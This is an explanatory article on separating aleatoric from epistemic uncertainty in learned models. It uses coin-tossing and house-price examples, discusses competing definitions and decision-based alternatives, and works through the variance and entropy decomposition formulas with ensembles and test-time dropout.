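# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in learned models, and why hyperparameters can make the split unreliable

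## The two kinds of uncertainty and what a learned model reports

A learned model can output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Researchers commonly divide this uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned.

Anna has tossed a particular coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads. Ben has never seen it. Both say the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. They run the same risk of losing a bet on that toss, but they would react very differently to new evidence. If the toss lands heads, Anna's estimate rises only to 50.05%, while Ben's rises to 67% if he began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Ben would also do well to pay to see twenty tosses before betting, but Anna would learn too little from them to justify paying.

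Aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if you knew the true distribution of outcomes given the chosen inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, defines it in much the same way. Nearly all of Anna's uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that true distribution, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Ben has a lot of this kind. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the final prediction, and it is the same for Anna and Ben. "The split" is the division of total uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

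Ben also can only guess how much of his uncertainty is noise. The coin might have two heads, in which case there is no aleatoric uncertainty. A learned model is usually somewhere between Anna and Ben, so the aleatoric uncertainty it outputs (its reported noise) is an estimate that may differ from the true noise in the data.

Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias can learn it by tossing the coin repeatedly. Senge, Bösner and colleagues simulated this in *Reliable Classification*, a 2014 paper on medical decision making, and measured both kinds of uncertainty as the tosses accumulated. For a fair coin, the uncertainty began as wholly epistemic and shifted towards wholly aleatoric. The total did not fall, because learning that a coin is fair doesn't help anyone predict the next toss.

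### What a model estimates

Suppose a model predicts a house's sale price, y, from the floor area, location and age in its listing, x. Two houses with identical listings can sell for different amounts, perhaps because one seller was in a hurry, so even a perfect forecaster could give only a distribution of prices for each listing. The usual notation for that true distribution is p(y|x), the probability of y given x. A learned model estimates p(y|x). For a given listing, it might output a typical price μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve.

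Training means adjusting the model's internal parameters until a loss function, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the recorded sales, is as low as possible. A common choice is the negative log-likelihood: minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the price the house really fetched. For a bell curve, leaving out a constant, it is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

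With prices in thousands of pounds, if the model outputs 300 for a house that sold for 330, a σ of 10 gives a loss of 6.8, a σ of 30 gives 3.9, and a σ of 100 gives 4.7. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so over many similar houses σ settles near the typical error. The model can therefore learn a noise level from sales records that contain only prices. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, point out that the method needs no "uncertainty labels". The reported noise results from minimizing this loss.

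A flexible enough model could memorise every past sale and be useless on the next one. To prevent this, the person training it adds a regulariser, a term that discourages some solutions, such as those with very large parameters. The full loss is then the misfit plus λ times the regulariser, so λ sets how strongly the regulariser counts. If λ is near zero, the model can still memorise the sales, and if λ is huge, the model may output almost the same price for every house. λ is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by the person training the model rather than learned from the data. People usually choose it by comparing several values on held-out data, here sales kept out of training.

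### Why one probability is not enough

Anna and Ben both said 50%, so we can't tell them apart from their answers. The same problem arises when a model averages the predictions of many candidate explanations of its data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show this with the coin example in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The average is one half whether every possible bias gets equal weight or a fair coin gets all the weight. Averaging removes the information about ignorance, which can't be recovered from the averaged probability alone.

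The remedy is to keep the candidates separate and assign each a probability. This gives a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. For a coin, a predictive distribution is one number, the probability q of heads, so a second-order distribution is a curve over q from 0 to 1. The standard family of such curves is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like running counts of heads and tails. Both bettors start with counts of one head and one tail, and Anna adds her 500 heads and 500 tails.

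| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order distribution | Beta(501, 501) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range holding the middle 95% | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| Height of the curve at q = 0.5 | about 25 | 1 |

Anna's curve is a narrow spike over 0.5, while Ben's is flat from 0 to 1. The centre of each curve is the probability that person would bet with, and the spread shows how much epistemic uncertainty there is about it. The sum of the two parameters, 1,002 for Anna and 2 for Ben, is the pseudo-count, the number of imaginary observations the distribution corresponds to.

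Ben's flat line implies definite claims, such as exactly a 10% chance that q is below 0.1, even though it looks like pure ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the problem with a cube. If someone spreads belief evenly over the possible side lengths, it is not spread evenly over the possible volumes, although knowing nothing about one means knowing nothing about the other. Somebody has to choose the starting curve, and when data are scarce, that choice noticeably affects the answer.

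For house prices, the second-order distribution is a distribution over bell curves, or pairs of μ and σ. A Bayesian method produces one by assigning probabilities to many settings of the model's parameters. Another option is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task, whose disagreement people read as epistemic uncertainty. Both take a lot of compute. Evidential deep learning takes less, because it trains one network to output the second-order distribution directly by minimising a loss. Its critics include Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), who conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that these methods quantify uncertainty poorly even where they perform well on practical tasks.

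### What people want the split for

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful when someone can wait, ask or gather more data, because the source of the uncertainty hardly matters if the model must answer with the information it has.

One such decision is which data to label. Labels cost money, so active learning uses the model's own uncertainty to choose which points to label. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which labelling the points with high epistemic uncertainty beat both random choice and choice by entropy, a general measure of uncertainty. Adding points with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help, just as a thousand more tosses of the coin would teach Anna next to nothing.

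Another is when to hand a case to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys models that can decline to predict and leave the case to a human expert. A small example in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) shows that the reason for declining makes a large difference. The inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which is lowest at x = −8, far from most inputs, and 2.66 at x = 0. A rule that declines wherever the noise variance exceeds 1 would answer only between about −12.7 and −3.3, where roughly one input in 1,800 falls. A rule that declines wherever the epistemic variance exceeds 1, for a model trained on ten points, answers close to the training data and declines far from them. Which rule is right depends on what happens to the declined case. A human expert who may know more than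 the model can help with epistemic uncertainty, but if the outcome is just as random for the expert, referral won't reduce the error.

The split also matters when choosing between collecting more data and accepting the risk. Suppose a mortgage lender's model has learned from 6,000 sales of terraced houses and 12 sales of houseboats, and outputs a total standard deviation of £40,000 for both. For the terraces this is real noise, because haggling moves prices by that much however much anyone knows about the house. Houseboat prices can be predicted to within £10,000 from the length and mooring in the listing, but 12 sales were too few for the model to learn the rule. With a correct split, the lender would pay for a hundred houseboat valuations, retrain the model, and lend with far more confidence. If the model instead reports the houseboat uncertainty as noise, the lender concludes that more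 valuations would not help and keeps a wide safety margin on every houseboat loan indefinitely. Checking the total against held-out sales would not reveal the error, because the total is correct.

The lender also needs the right kind of extra data, since another 6,000 terraces would do little to reduce the uncertainty about houseboats. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses an extreme case of this sort to prove that the field's usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, conflicts with the field's usual measure of it.

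These decisions do not all need the same score, so a split that is good enough for one can be poor for another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the best possible score for each. A model that abstains to keep its error rate low should use total uncertainty. If the aim is to abstain only where a perfect model would have done better, the right score is epistemic uncertainty. For choosing which points to label, the best score is how much labelling a point would lower the retrained model's error across all inputs.

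### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from *alea*, Latin for a die. As Gruber and colleagues recount, historians first used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for two old ideas of probability, as a stable frequency and as a degree of belief. Risk analysts, who had to reason about rare disasters, then adopted the words for uncertainty in engineering models. The standard reference in that field is a 1996 paper in which Hora warned that a clean separation is often impossible. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes a safety study of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in the United States. The study classed disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as aleatoric, and inputs that the analysts could not determine precisely as epistemic.

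Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning in 2014, and Kendall and Gal made it familiar in deep learning three years later. Its meaning narrowed over time. For Hora, the missing knowledge could be expert judgement, further variables or the right type of model. Gruber and colleagues observe that deep learning researchers tend to assume their networks are flexible enough to represent the true model, so that only the parameters are unknown. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) likewise says that the field usually ties epistemic uncertainty to the parameters after training.

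Both papers that imported the idea tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty behave as their definitions require. Senge and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on increasingly large samples from the records of 1,199 patients with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the samples grew, while aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly at first and then stayed at about 0.1. The more flexible classifier had much higher epistemic uncertainty on the same patients, which is reasonable because it started with fewer assumptions and had more to learn.

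Kendall and Gal trained networks to judge distance from single photographs. Going from a quarter of the training set to all of it cut the epistemic variance from 7.73 to 2.78 but barely changed the aleatoric variance, which went from 0.506 to 0.485. In a second task, labelling the contents of street scenes, the aleatoric variance was 0.106 with a quarter of the data, 0.156 with half and 0.111 with all of it. They call this approximately constant, but the value with half the data is at least 40% above the other two, even though the test images were the same each time.

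Those experiments changed the amount of data, but the person training a model can also change λ while keeping the data fixed. In several evidential methods, as Shen and colleagues explain, λ balances a term that fits the labels against a regulariser that pulls the second-order distribution towards a fixed starting curve, and changing λ can change the reported noise. We would expect the epistemic part to change, because λ affects what the model learns. A change in the reported data noise is harder to explain, because the noise in house prices comes from buyers and sellers, and retraining a model on their past sales does not change how they behaved.

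## Deciding what counts as noise

Giving a model different inputs changes the noise in its data, while retraining it does not. Researchers often describe aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, but this description is incomplete unless they say what they are holding fixed.

If you know only that a coin is fair, your uncertainty about the next toss is all noise. Now suppose you also know that the coin leaves the thumb heads up, rising at 2.45 metres per second and spinning 20 times a second, and that it lands in a palm at the height where it started. It spends half a second in the air, makes ten full turns and lands heads up.

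How well you can predict such a toss depends on how accurately you measure its speed. If you know the spin exactly but your speed gauge is typically off by 10%, the probability of heads is still 50%. It rises to 79% with a typical error of 2%, and to 99% with an error of 1%. If the measurements imply ten and a quarter turns, so that the coin arrives edge-on, even a slightly inaccurate gauge leaves the probability at 50%.

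*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) also treats uncertainty about the coin's result as epistemic for someone with a physical model and the starting conditions, but says it is more natural in most circumstances to call it aleatory, the engineers' word for aleatoric. Gruber and colleagues make the argument with a die and conclude that one can separate the two kinds of uncertainty only for a given model and given data.

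### Adding a column to the data

Suppose houses with identical listings sell for £300,000 on average. The seller's situation, such as moving abroad or divorcing, shifts the price with a standard deviation of £10,000, and haggling independently shifts it with a standard deviation of £5,000. With prices in thousands of pounds, the variances are 100 and 25, which add up to 125. If the data don't record the seller's situation, all 125 counts as noise.

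Someone now adds a column for the situation. At first no past sale has an entry there, so the model cannot learn what "moving abroad" does to a price. The total is still 125, but 100 of it is now epistemic. For a Bayesian model that starts with the correct spreads, the epistemic part after n sales by people moving abroad is 100/(1 + 4n).

| | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
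| No column, very many sales | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Column added, no entries yet | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 sales by people moving abroad | 25 | 5.9 | 30.9 |
| 100 sales by people moving abroad | 25 | 0.2 | 25.2 |

Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an extreme example in which two classes of points overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when plotted on two, so the second feature removes all the noise. They add that extra features generally raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

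So a new column may not be worth adding. Recording each house's door number, for example, would give the model more to learn and remove almost no noise. An informative column can't raise the true noise variance on average, but it can raise it for particular houses. Recording whether the seller is divorcing would do this for divorcing sellers' houses if their prices vary more.

What counts as noise can also depend on the model class, the set of functions that training can choose from. Suppose an outcome equals x² exactly, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and someone fits a straight line. The best line is flat at 1/3 and leaves a mean squared error of about 0.089 no matter how much data they collect. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution.

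*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, describes two views of this leftover error. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the chosen class cannot remove, which makes the whole 0.089 aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold the other view, that the error is epistemic because a richer class would remove it. They are right if aleatoric uncertainty is what remains once you know the true distribution of outcomes given x, because anyone who knew the rule here could predict every outcome exactly.

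### Who draws the line

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) leave it to the modeller to decide what counts as noise. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers who assess the risk of structural failure, they call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a refined model could reduce it, and aleatory otherwise.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite them with approval but emphasize the setting, by which they mean the inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the true distribution of the data. In their account, the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on this setting, so two people with the same setting should draw it in the same place, whatever each plans to do next.

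The two accounts differ when two lenders use the same listings and the same model, but only one can call sellers to ask why they are moving. The lender who can call has more epistemic uncertainty under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account. Under Hüllermeier and Waegeman's, both lenders face the same noise until one adds the sellers' reasons to the data as a column. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's account is the better basis for a published number, because an outsider can check which columns a model used more easily than what its maker foresaw. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's is more useful to a lender deciding whether to call sellers.

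The choice of model can affect real designs. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of guidelines for estimating earthquake hazard, considers two models for a site in the eastern United States. One scatters earthquakes at random across a region, while the other puts them on faults whose number, position and stress are poorly known. Both give about the same mean hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty, which shifts the median hazard curve. Engineers sometimes prefer the median to the mean, and decisions based on it then depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

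### The determinist objection

A determinist would reply that none of these examples contain noise. The way a coin leaves the thumb determines how it lands, and "noise" just means whatever nobody measured. The National Academies review quotes a passage that attributes a similar view to the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Morris DeGroot, that there is only one kind of uncertainty and it comes from lack of knowledge.

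That view doesn't require determinism. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that uncertainty is personal, and that someone who believes in real randomness is still just uncertain about the outcome. It relies on a theorem of de Finetti's. Suppose your probability for any sequence of coin tosses, however long, depends only on the number of heads and not on their order. Your beliefs are then exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias q and holds a second-order distribution over q. You can therefore use the mathematics of chance without believing that chance exists.

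*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates noise that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model from randomness that belongs to the underlying theory. Radioactive decay is an example of the second kind, since on the standard account of quantum mechanics, no measurement would let you predict when a particular atom will decay. The distinction doesn't help much with house prices, which may well be deterministic.

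A more useful reply is that distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps people decide what to do even if the determinist is right. Gruber and colleagues point out that determinists and their opponents agree that in most applications nobody can predict the outcome from the recorded inputs without error, and that treating the relationship as random works well.

The distinction doesn't affect every decision, though. According to the National Academies review, a rational person should view a bet on a coin the same way just before the toss and just after it, while the coin is still covered, even though the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic. The distinction starts to matter when the person is offered a look at the coin. It also matters for a building that will stand for decades. If the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit, the owner must pay for an expensive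 retrofit, but a fall in the estimate saves little, so the owner should care how much new research might change it.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen add that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Suppose a lender makes 100 houseboat loans, and the error in each valuation has a standard deviation of £40,000. If the errors come from haggling, they are independent and mostly cancel, so the average error has a standard deviation of £4,000. If they come from not knowing the general level of houseboat prices, every valuation is wrong by the same amount, so the average error still has a standard deviation of £40,000. A lender who mistook this shared error for independent noise would hold a tenth of the reserve it needed.

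### Where the definitions conflict

Even with the setting fixed, researchers disagree about what makes epistemic uncertainty large. Suppose Ben still treats every bias as equally likely, while Cara knows that her coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks each equally likely. Both give heads a 50% chance, but which of them has more epistemic uncertainty depends on which view one takes.

The ICLR post uses this example, with a learner in place of the bettors, and presents well-grounded arguments for opposite answers. A common approach measures disagreement among the candidates, calculated as how much, on average, learning the true bias would reduce uncertainty about the next toss. Cara scores 1 bit, which is the maximum and equals the uncertainty of a fair toss, and Ben scores 0.28 bits. Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms under which epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a learner rules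 out candidates. Under these axioms, Ben has the maximum and Cara has almost none, because she has only two candidates left. A third approach measures how much training data lies near the input, which gives no fixed answer for either bettor.

Both answers have some merit. If Ben found out that his coin had two identical faces, he would have learned a great deal, yet his epistemic uncertainty, as measured by disagreement, would rise from 0.28 to 1 bit. But a single toss would tell Cara everything and Ben only a little. Disagreement is the better guide for deciding whether a toss is worthwhile, while the number of surviving candidates better describes how far learning has progressed. Readers need to know which of these a paper means by "epistemic uncertainty".

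Aleatoric uncertainty is harder to define for chatbots because they can ask for more information. Suppose a user asks for the train fare to Newport, and half the people who ask this mean the Newport in Wales and half mean the one in Essex. Training on a million more such conversations would only confirm the 50–50 split, so the uncertainty is aleatoric given the words typed so far, but the chatbot can remove it by asking which Newport the user means.

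The ICLR post notes that a chatbot asking a question differs from adding a column to a table, because the set of possible inputs, all strings of text, stays the same. The conversation only moves from one string to another. One could say that the uncertainty at the first string never fell and is therefore aleatoric, or call it epistemic because the chatbot could always have asked a question. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the post describes a third option, in which the uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions and aleatoric after that.

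Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two separate properties, the source of an uncertainty and whether it can be reduced. Young credits this distinction to Baan and colleagues. The doubt about Newport, for example, comes from the user's wording and not from a gap in the training, but it is still easy to reduce.

### Seven quantities under two names

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot be fixed because researchers need more than two concepts. Their main example is Kendall and Gal's influential 2017 paper, which describes aleatoric uncertainty both as noise inherent in the observations and as uncertainty that more data could not reduce. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that these descriptions fit different mathematical quantities.

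They find four quantities that people call aleatoric and three that people call epistemic. A coin can illustrate all seven. Suppose Ben is about to bet on a new coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but he doesn't know this and again starts with a flat curve.

| Quantity | Usual name | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a toss that Ben would still have after endless tosses | Aleatoric | 0.47 |
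| Randomness in a training set of 1,000 tosses | Aleatoric | 469 |
| Randomness in the toss that someone uses to test him | Aleatoric | 0.47, if it is the same coin |
| Uncertainty about a toss if he knew the bias, averaged over his candidates | Aleatoric | 0.72 |
| Fall in his uncertainty about a toss after endless tosses | Epistemic | 0.53 |
| Entropy of his curve over the bias | Epistemic | 0 |
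| His total uncertainty minus the average over his candidates | Epistemic | 0.28 |

The zero is correct, since the entropy of a continuous quantity can be zero or negative. It is zero for a flat curve between 0 and 1 and −3.9 for Anna's narrow curve.

The standard formula splits uncertainty using the two averages over candidates, 0.72 and 0.28 bits. As measures of the uncertainty that infinite data would leave and remove, respectively, they are off by 0.25 bits in opposite directions. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat them as estimates, which are the best available under the model's own beliefs but can be badly wrong when data are scarce.

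Noise in the training data can differ completely from the uncertainty of a prediction. In another of their examples, the task is to predict a coin's bias from tosses of a fair coin. As the tosses accumulate, their total randomness grows without limit while uncertainty about the bias falls towards zero.

### Starting from a decision

The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), proposes a replacement that begins with what someone has to decide. There is an action a, an unknown fact z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) that gives the cost of taking that action when that fact holds. Given beliefs p about z, the uncertainty is the loss you expect from the action that looks best to you:

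h(p) = minimum over a of the average of ℓ(a, z) under p

The loss then determines the measure of uncertainty, h. It is the variance when the prediction is a single number scored by squared error, and the entropy when the prediction is a probability distribution scored by negative log-likelihood.

The paper then looks at what new data would do. Suppose you have n observations and could collect m more according to a policy π, a rule for which data to gather. The expected uncertainty reduction is

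h(pₙ) − average of h(pₙ₊ₘ) over the data that π might bring in

As m grows without limit, the original uncertainty splits into a reducible part and an irreducible part. Both can depend on π, just as the mortgage lender's gain depended on buying houseboat valuations rather than more terrace sales.

Suppose Ben must call the next toss of Anna's coin and loses £1 if he is wrong. His uncertainty, measured as his expected loss, is 50p. He expects that seeing one toss first would cut it to 33p, seeing twenty would cut it to 26p, and seeing endless tosses would cut it to 25p. He should therefore pay up to 24p to see twenty tosses. Anna has already seen a thousand, so she should pay less than a fifth of a penny to see twenty more.

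The value of more data depends on the loss. A second toss wouldn't help Ben call the coin, because it would either confirm the call he was going to make or return him to a tie. If he instead had to report a probability and were scored by log-likelihood, the second toss would improve his expected score by 0.044 bits.

This approach has advantages over the usual split. The loss determines the measure of uncertainty, so nobody has to argue about whether variance or entropy is right. The method works for any procedure that turns data into predictions, including a single network with no second-order distribution. It also requires people to specify which data they mean when they call uncertainty reducible.

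The drawback is that the true reduction depends on data nobody has yet, so in practice the model has to simulate them, and its simulations are only as good as its beliefs. If the coin is in fact fair, twenty tosses would lower Ben's measured uncertainty by 8p on average, not the 24p he expected. His actual losses wouldn't fall at all, because no way of calling a fair coin does better than guessing. The paper therefore distinguishes a model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread of real outcomes, and insists on testing against outside data. It also advises putting less emphasis on the endless-data split and estimating the effect of a realistic amount of new data.

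Users also lose the convenience of one pair of numbers per prediction. Two people with the same model and different losses will get different answers, and the loss can be hard to specify. Someone who wants to know how noisy a sensor is, with no particular decision in mind, must still choose a measure of spread and estimate it from repeated readings.

Bickford Smith and colleagues want to drop the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The ICLR post proposes keeping them as rough labels, as long as authors define exactly what they mean. Precise definitions are enough for most purposes, because they expose the problems in the table above. For decisions about buying data, the expected reduction in uncertainty is the better quantity, since it is what the buyer is paying for.

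### Doubt about the training procedure

Even the decision-based approach takes a training procedure as given, and uncertainty about which procedure to use doesn't fit comfortably as either aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose someone trains an ensemble of networks to rate how good a situation is by human values. The scatter in people's ratings counts as noise, and disagreement within the ensemble shows how much runs of the same procedure differ. Neither measures uncertainty about whether to train on quick ratings or instead on the choices people make or the judgements they reach after long discussion.

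We can usually use held-out sales to choose between two procedures for predicting house prices. When the target is human values, each procedure defines a correct label differently, so there is no agreed p(y|x) against which to measure error. Gruber and colleagues count everything except the variance of the outcome given the inputs as epistemic, so their definition would make this doubt epistemic by default, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it.

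*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts doubts of this sort in a separate category, ontological uncertainty, which concerns whether the whole frame of an analysis is adequate. It argues that averaging over several models is sound only within the collection that somebody specified. One could train networks by five procedures and treat their disagreement as epistemic, which would at least show how much the choice of procedure matters, but somebody would still have to choose the five and decide how to weight them.

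### What to write down first

Before computing a split, write down:

- the inputs, including how accurately someone measured them, because the noise is always noise given these inputs
- the model class, and whether error that the best model in it cannot remove will count as aleatoric or epistemic
- the loss, meaning the decision that depends on the prediction and what each mistake would cost
- the data you could still gather, including new columns and follow-up questions as well as new cases, and what they would cost

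## Computing the split

Both standard formulas start from several predictions for the same input, each from a different plausible model. One splits a variance and suits numerical outcomes, such as house prices. The other splits an entropy and suits outcomes that fall into classes, such as whether a house will sell within a month. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues set out both in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017).

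### Splitting a variance

Suppose three networks in an ensemble predict the price of one house, in hundreds of thousands of pounds. Each outputs a mean and a variance.

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Network 2 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| Network 3 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

If we pick a network at random and then draw a price from its bell curve, the variance of that price is the total uncertainty.

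Any variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For a network with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared price is σ² + μ². Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

total = average of σ² + [average of μ² − (average of μ)²]

The part in square brackets is the variance of the means. This result is the law of total variance, and people read its two terms as the split:

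total = average predicted variance (aleatoric) + variance of predicted means (epistemic)

Here the average variance is 0.25, which is the aleatoric part. The means average 2.0, and their squared distances from 2.0 are 0, 0.16 and 0.16. These average 0.107, which is the epistemic part. The total is 0.357.

Some software divides the squared distances by one less than the number of networks, which would make the epistemic part 0.16 instead of 0.107. With small ensembles, anyone comparing two published splits should check which convention each one uses. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to get back to ordinary units, but the two parts then no longer sum to the total. In this example, the noise is £50,000, the epistemic part £33,000 and the total £60,000.

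The three networks also disagree about how noisy the price is, and the formula leaves this out. Suppose one network predicts a price of exactly 2.0, while another gives equal chances to 1.9 and 2.1. Their means are equal, so the epistemic variance is zero, even though a single sale would show which network was right. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends an entropy-based split for such cases, because it uses the whole shape of each predicted distribution.

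### Splitting an entropy

The entropy of a set of class probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

Call one classifier's probabilities p and the average over all the classifiers p̄. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄). It splits in three steps:

1. Because p̄ is an average, H(p̄) equals the average over classifiers of −Σ p log p̄.
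2. Replace log p̄ with log p − log(p/p̄), which is the same number.
3. The log p piece gives each classifier's own entropy, and the other piece measures how far that classifier is from the average.

The result is

H(p̄) = average of H(p) (aleatoric) + average of Σ p log(p/p̄) (epistemic)

The epistemic term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters, which is how much learning one would tell you about the other. Two pairs of classifiers with the same average prediction can have very different splits:

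| | One outputs (0.9, 0.1), the other (0.1, 0.9) | Both output (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total, in nats | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Epistemic | 0.368 | 0 |

We can check the 0.368 by calculating how much one observation reduces our uncertainty about which classifier is right. If we trust the two disagreeing classifiers equally, that uncertainty starts at 0.693 nats. If the first class then occurs, the odds on the first classifier become 9 to 1, which leaves 0.325 nats. The second class would leave the same amount, so the observation removes 0.368 nats either way.

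This makes mutual information a natural score for choosing which data to label. Depeweg and colleagues tested it on a curve whose noise varied along its length, with 750 training points clustered in three places. The epistemic term was highest in the gaps between clusters, but total uncertainty did not distinguish the gaps. After 150 rounds of choosing new points, the network whose points were chosen using the epistemic term had a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for the one using the total. On a task with two-peaked noise, the log-likelihoods were almost equal because total and epistemic uncertainty followed a similar pattern.

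The split in these experiments also depended on α, a hyperparameter of the method that approximated the Bayesian calculation. The split resembled the one from a slower, gold-standard method when α was 1, but not when α was 0.5 or 0.

For numerical outcomes, entropy also depends on the units. The entropy of a bell curve is ½ log(2πeσ²), so noise with a standard deviation of £10,000 has an entropy of 3.7 nats if prices are in thousands of pounds and −3.2 nats if they are in millions. Mutual information does not change with the units, a point *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) makes in more general terms. The aleatoric percentage of a house price's entropy therefore has no meaning, because it would change with the units.

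### Where the predictions come from

The variance formula needs a σ² from each model. David Nix and Andreas Weigend described a network that supplies one in 1994. It has one output for the mean and another for the variance. Kendall and Gal used this design for images, with the network outputting s = log σ² and minimising

½ e^(−s) (y − μ)² + ½ s

This is the negative log-likelihood for a normal distribution, written so that the variance is positive whatever number the network outputs for s. The factor e^(−s) reduces the weight of errors where the predicted noise is high. If the network triples σ for some input, the squared error there counts a ninth as much, so mislabelled examples affect training less. The same weighting can also cause the network to underfit inputs that are hard to learn but not noisy.

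A single such network produces only one mean per input, so it gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble provides one by combining several networks trained from different random starting points. According to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the computation required usually limits ensembles to between five and ten members, which is a coarse sample of the plausible models and affects the epistemic estimate most.

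The meaning of the members' disagreement depends on how the members differ. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides epistemic variance into variance from the training sample and variance from randomness in the training procedure. If every member trains on the same data, their disagreement reflects only the randomness in the procedure. Ten networks trained on the same 12 houseboat sales will all predict low prices if those 12 boats happened to be cheap. To capture that risk, each network would need its own resample of the data. Young also proves that training members to predict well can remove the disagreement that people interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

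Test-time dropout takes less compute to train than an ensemble. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. People normally turn it off when making predictions, but test-time dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the different outputs as if they came from an ensemble. Kendall and Gal interpret these runs as samples from an approximate Bayesian distribution over the parameters. However, the runs all use one trained network, and the person training it chooses how many units to drop. That choice also implies a noise level.

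| Procedure | What varies between predictions | Training runs | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a variance output | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble on the same data | Randomness in training | Usually 5 to 10 | Usually 5 to 10 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | Randomness in training and the training sample | Usually 5 to 10 | Usually 5 to 10 |
| Test-time dropout | Which units are off | 1 | 50 in Kendall and Gal's tests |

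Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process an image. The variance output added almost no time, but 50 dropout runs often made prediction 50 times slower, at about 7.5 seconds per image. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers avoid most of this slowdown because they can reuse the earlier layers' output across runs.

The split is even harder to compute for large language models. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) say that there is no practical way to estimate mutual information at that scale. They instead use the variance of a predicted probability, which they approximate from a single model by measuring how sensitive the probability is to small changes in the parameters. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that the split then assumes that the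 single model's prediction equals the average over all plausible models.

The resulting numbers can still help predict whether a model's answer is right. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this on school maths problems and logic puzzles, using the way uncertainty changed during the model's written reasoning. Their best AUROC was 0.807, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. The epistemic signal alone predicted slightly less well than the aleatoric ones.

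### What Kendall and Gal found

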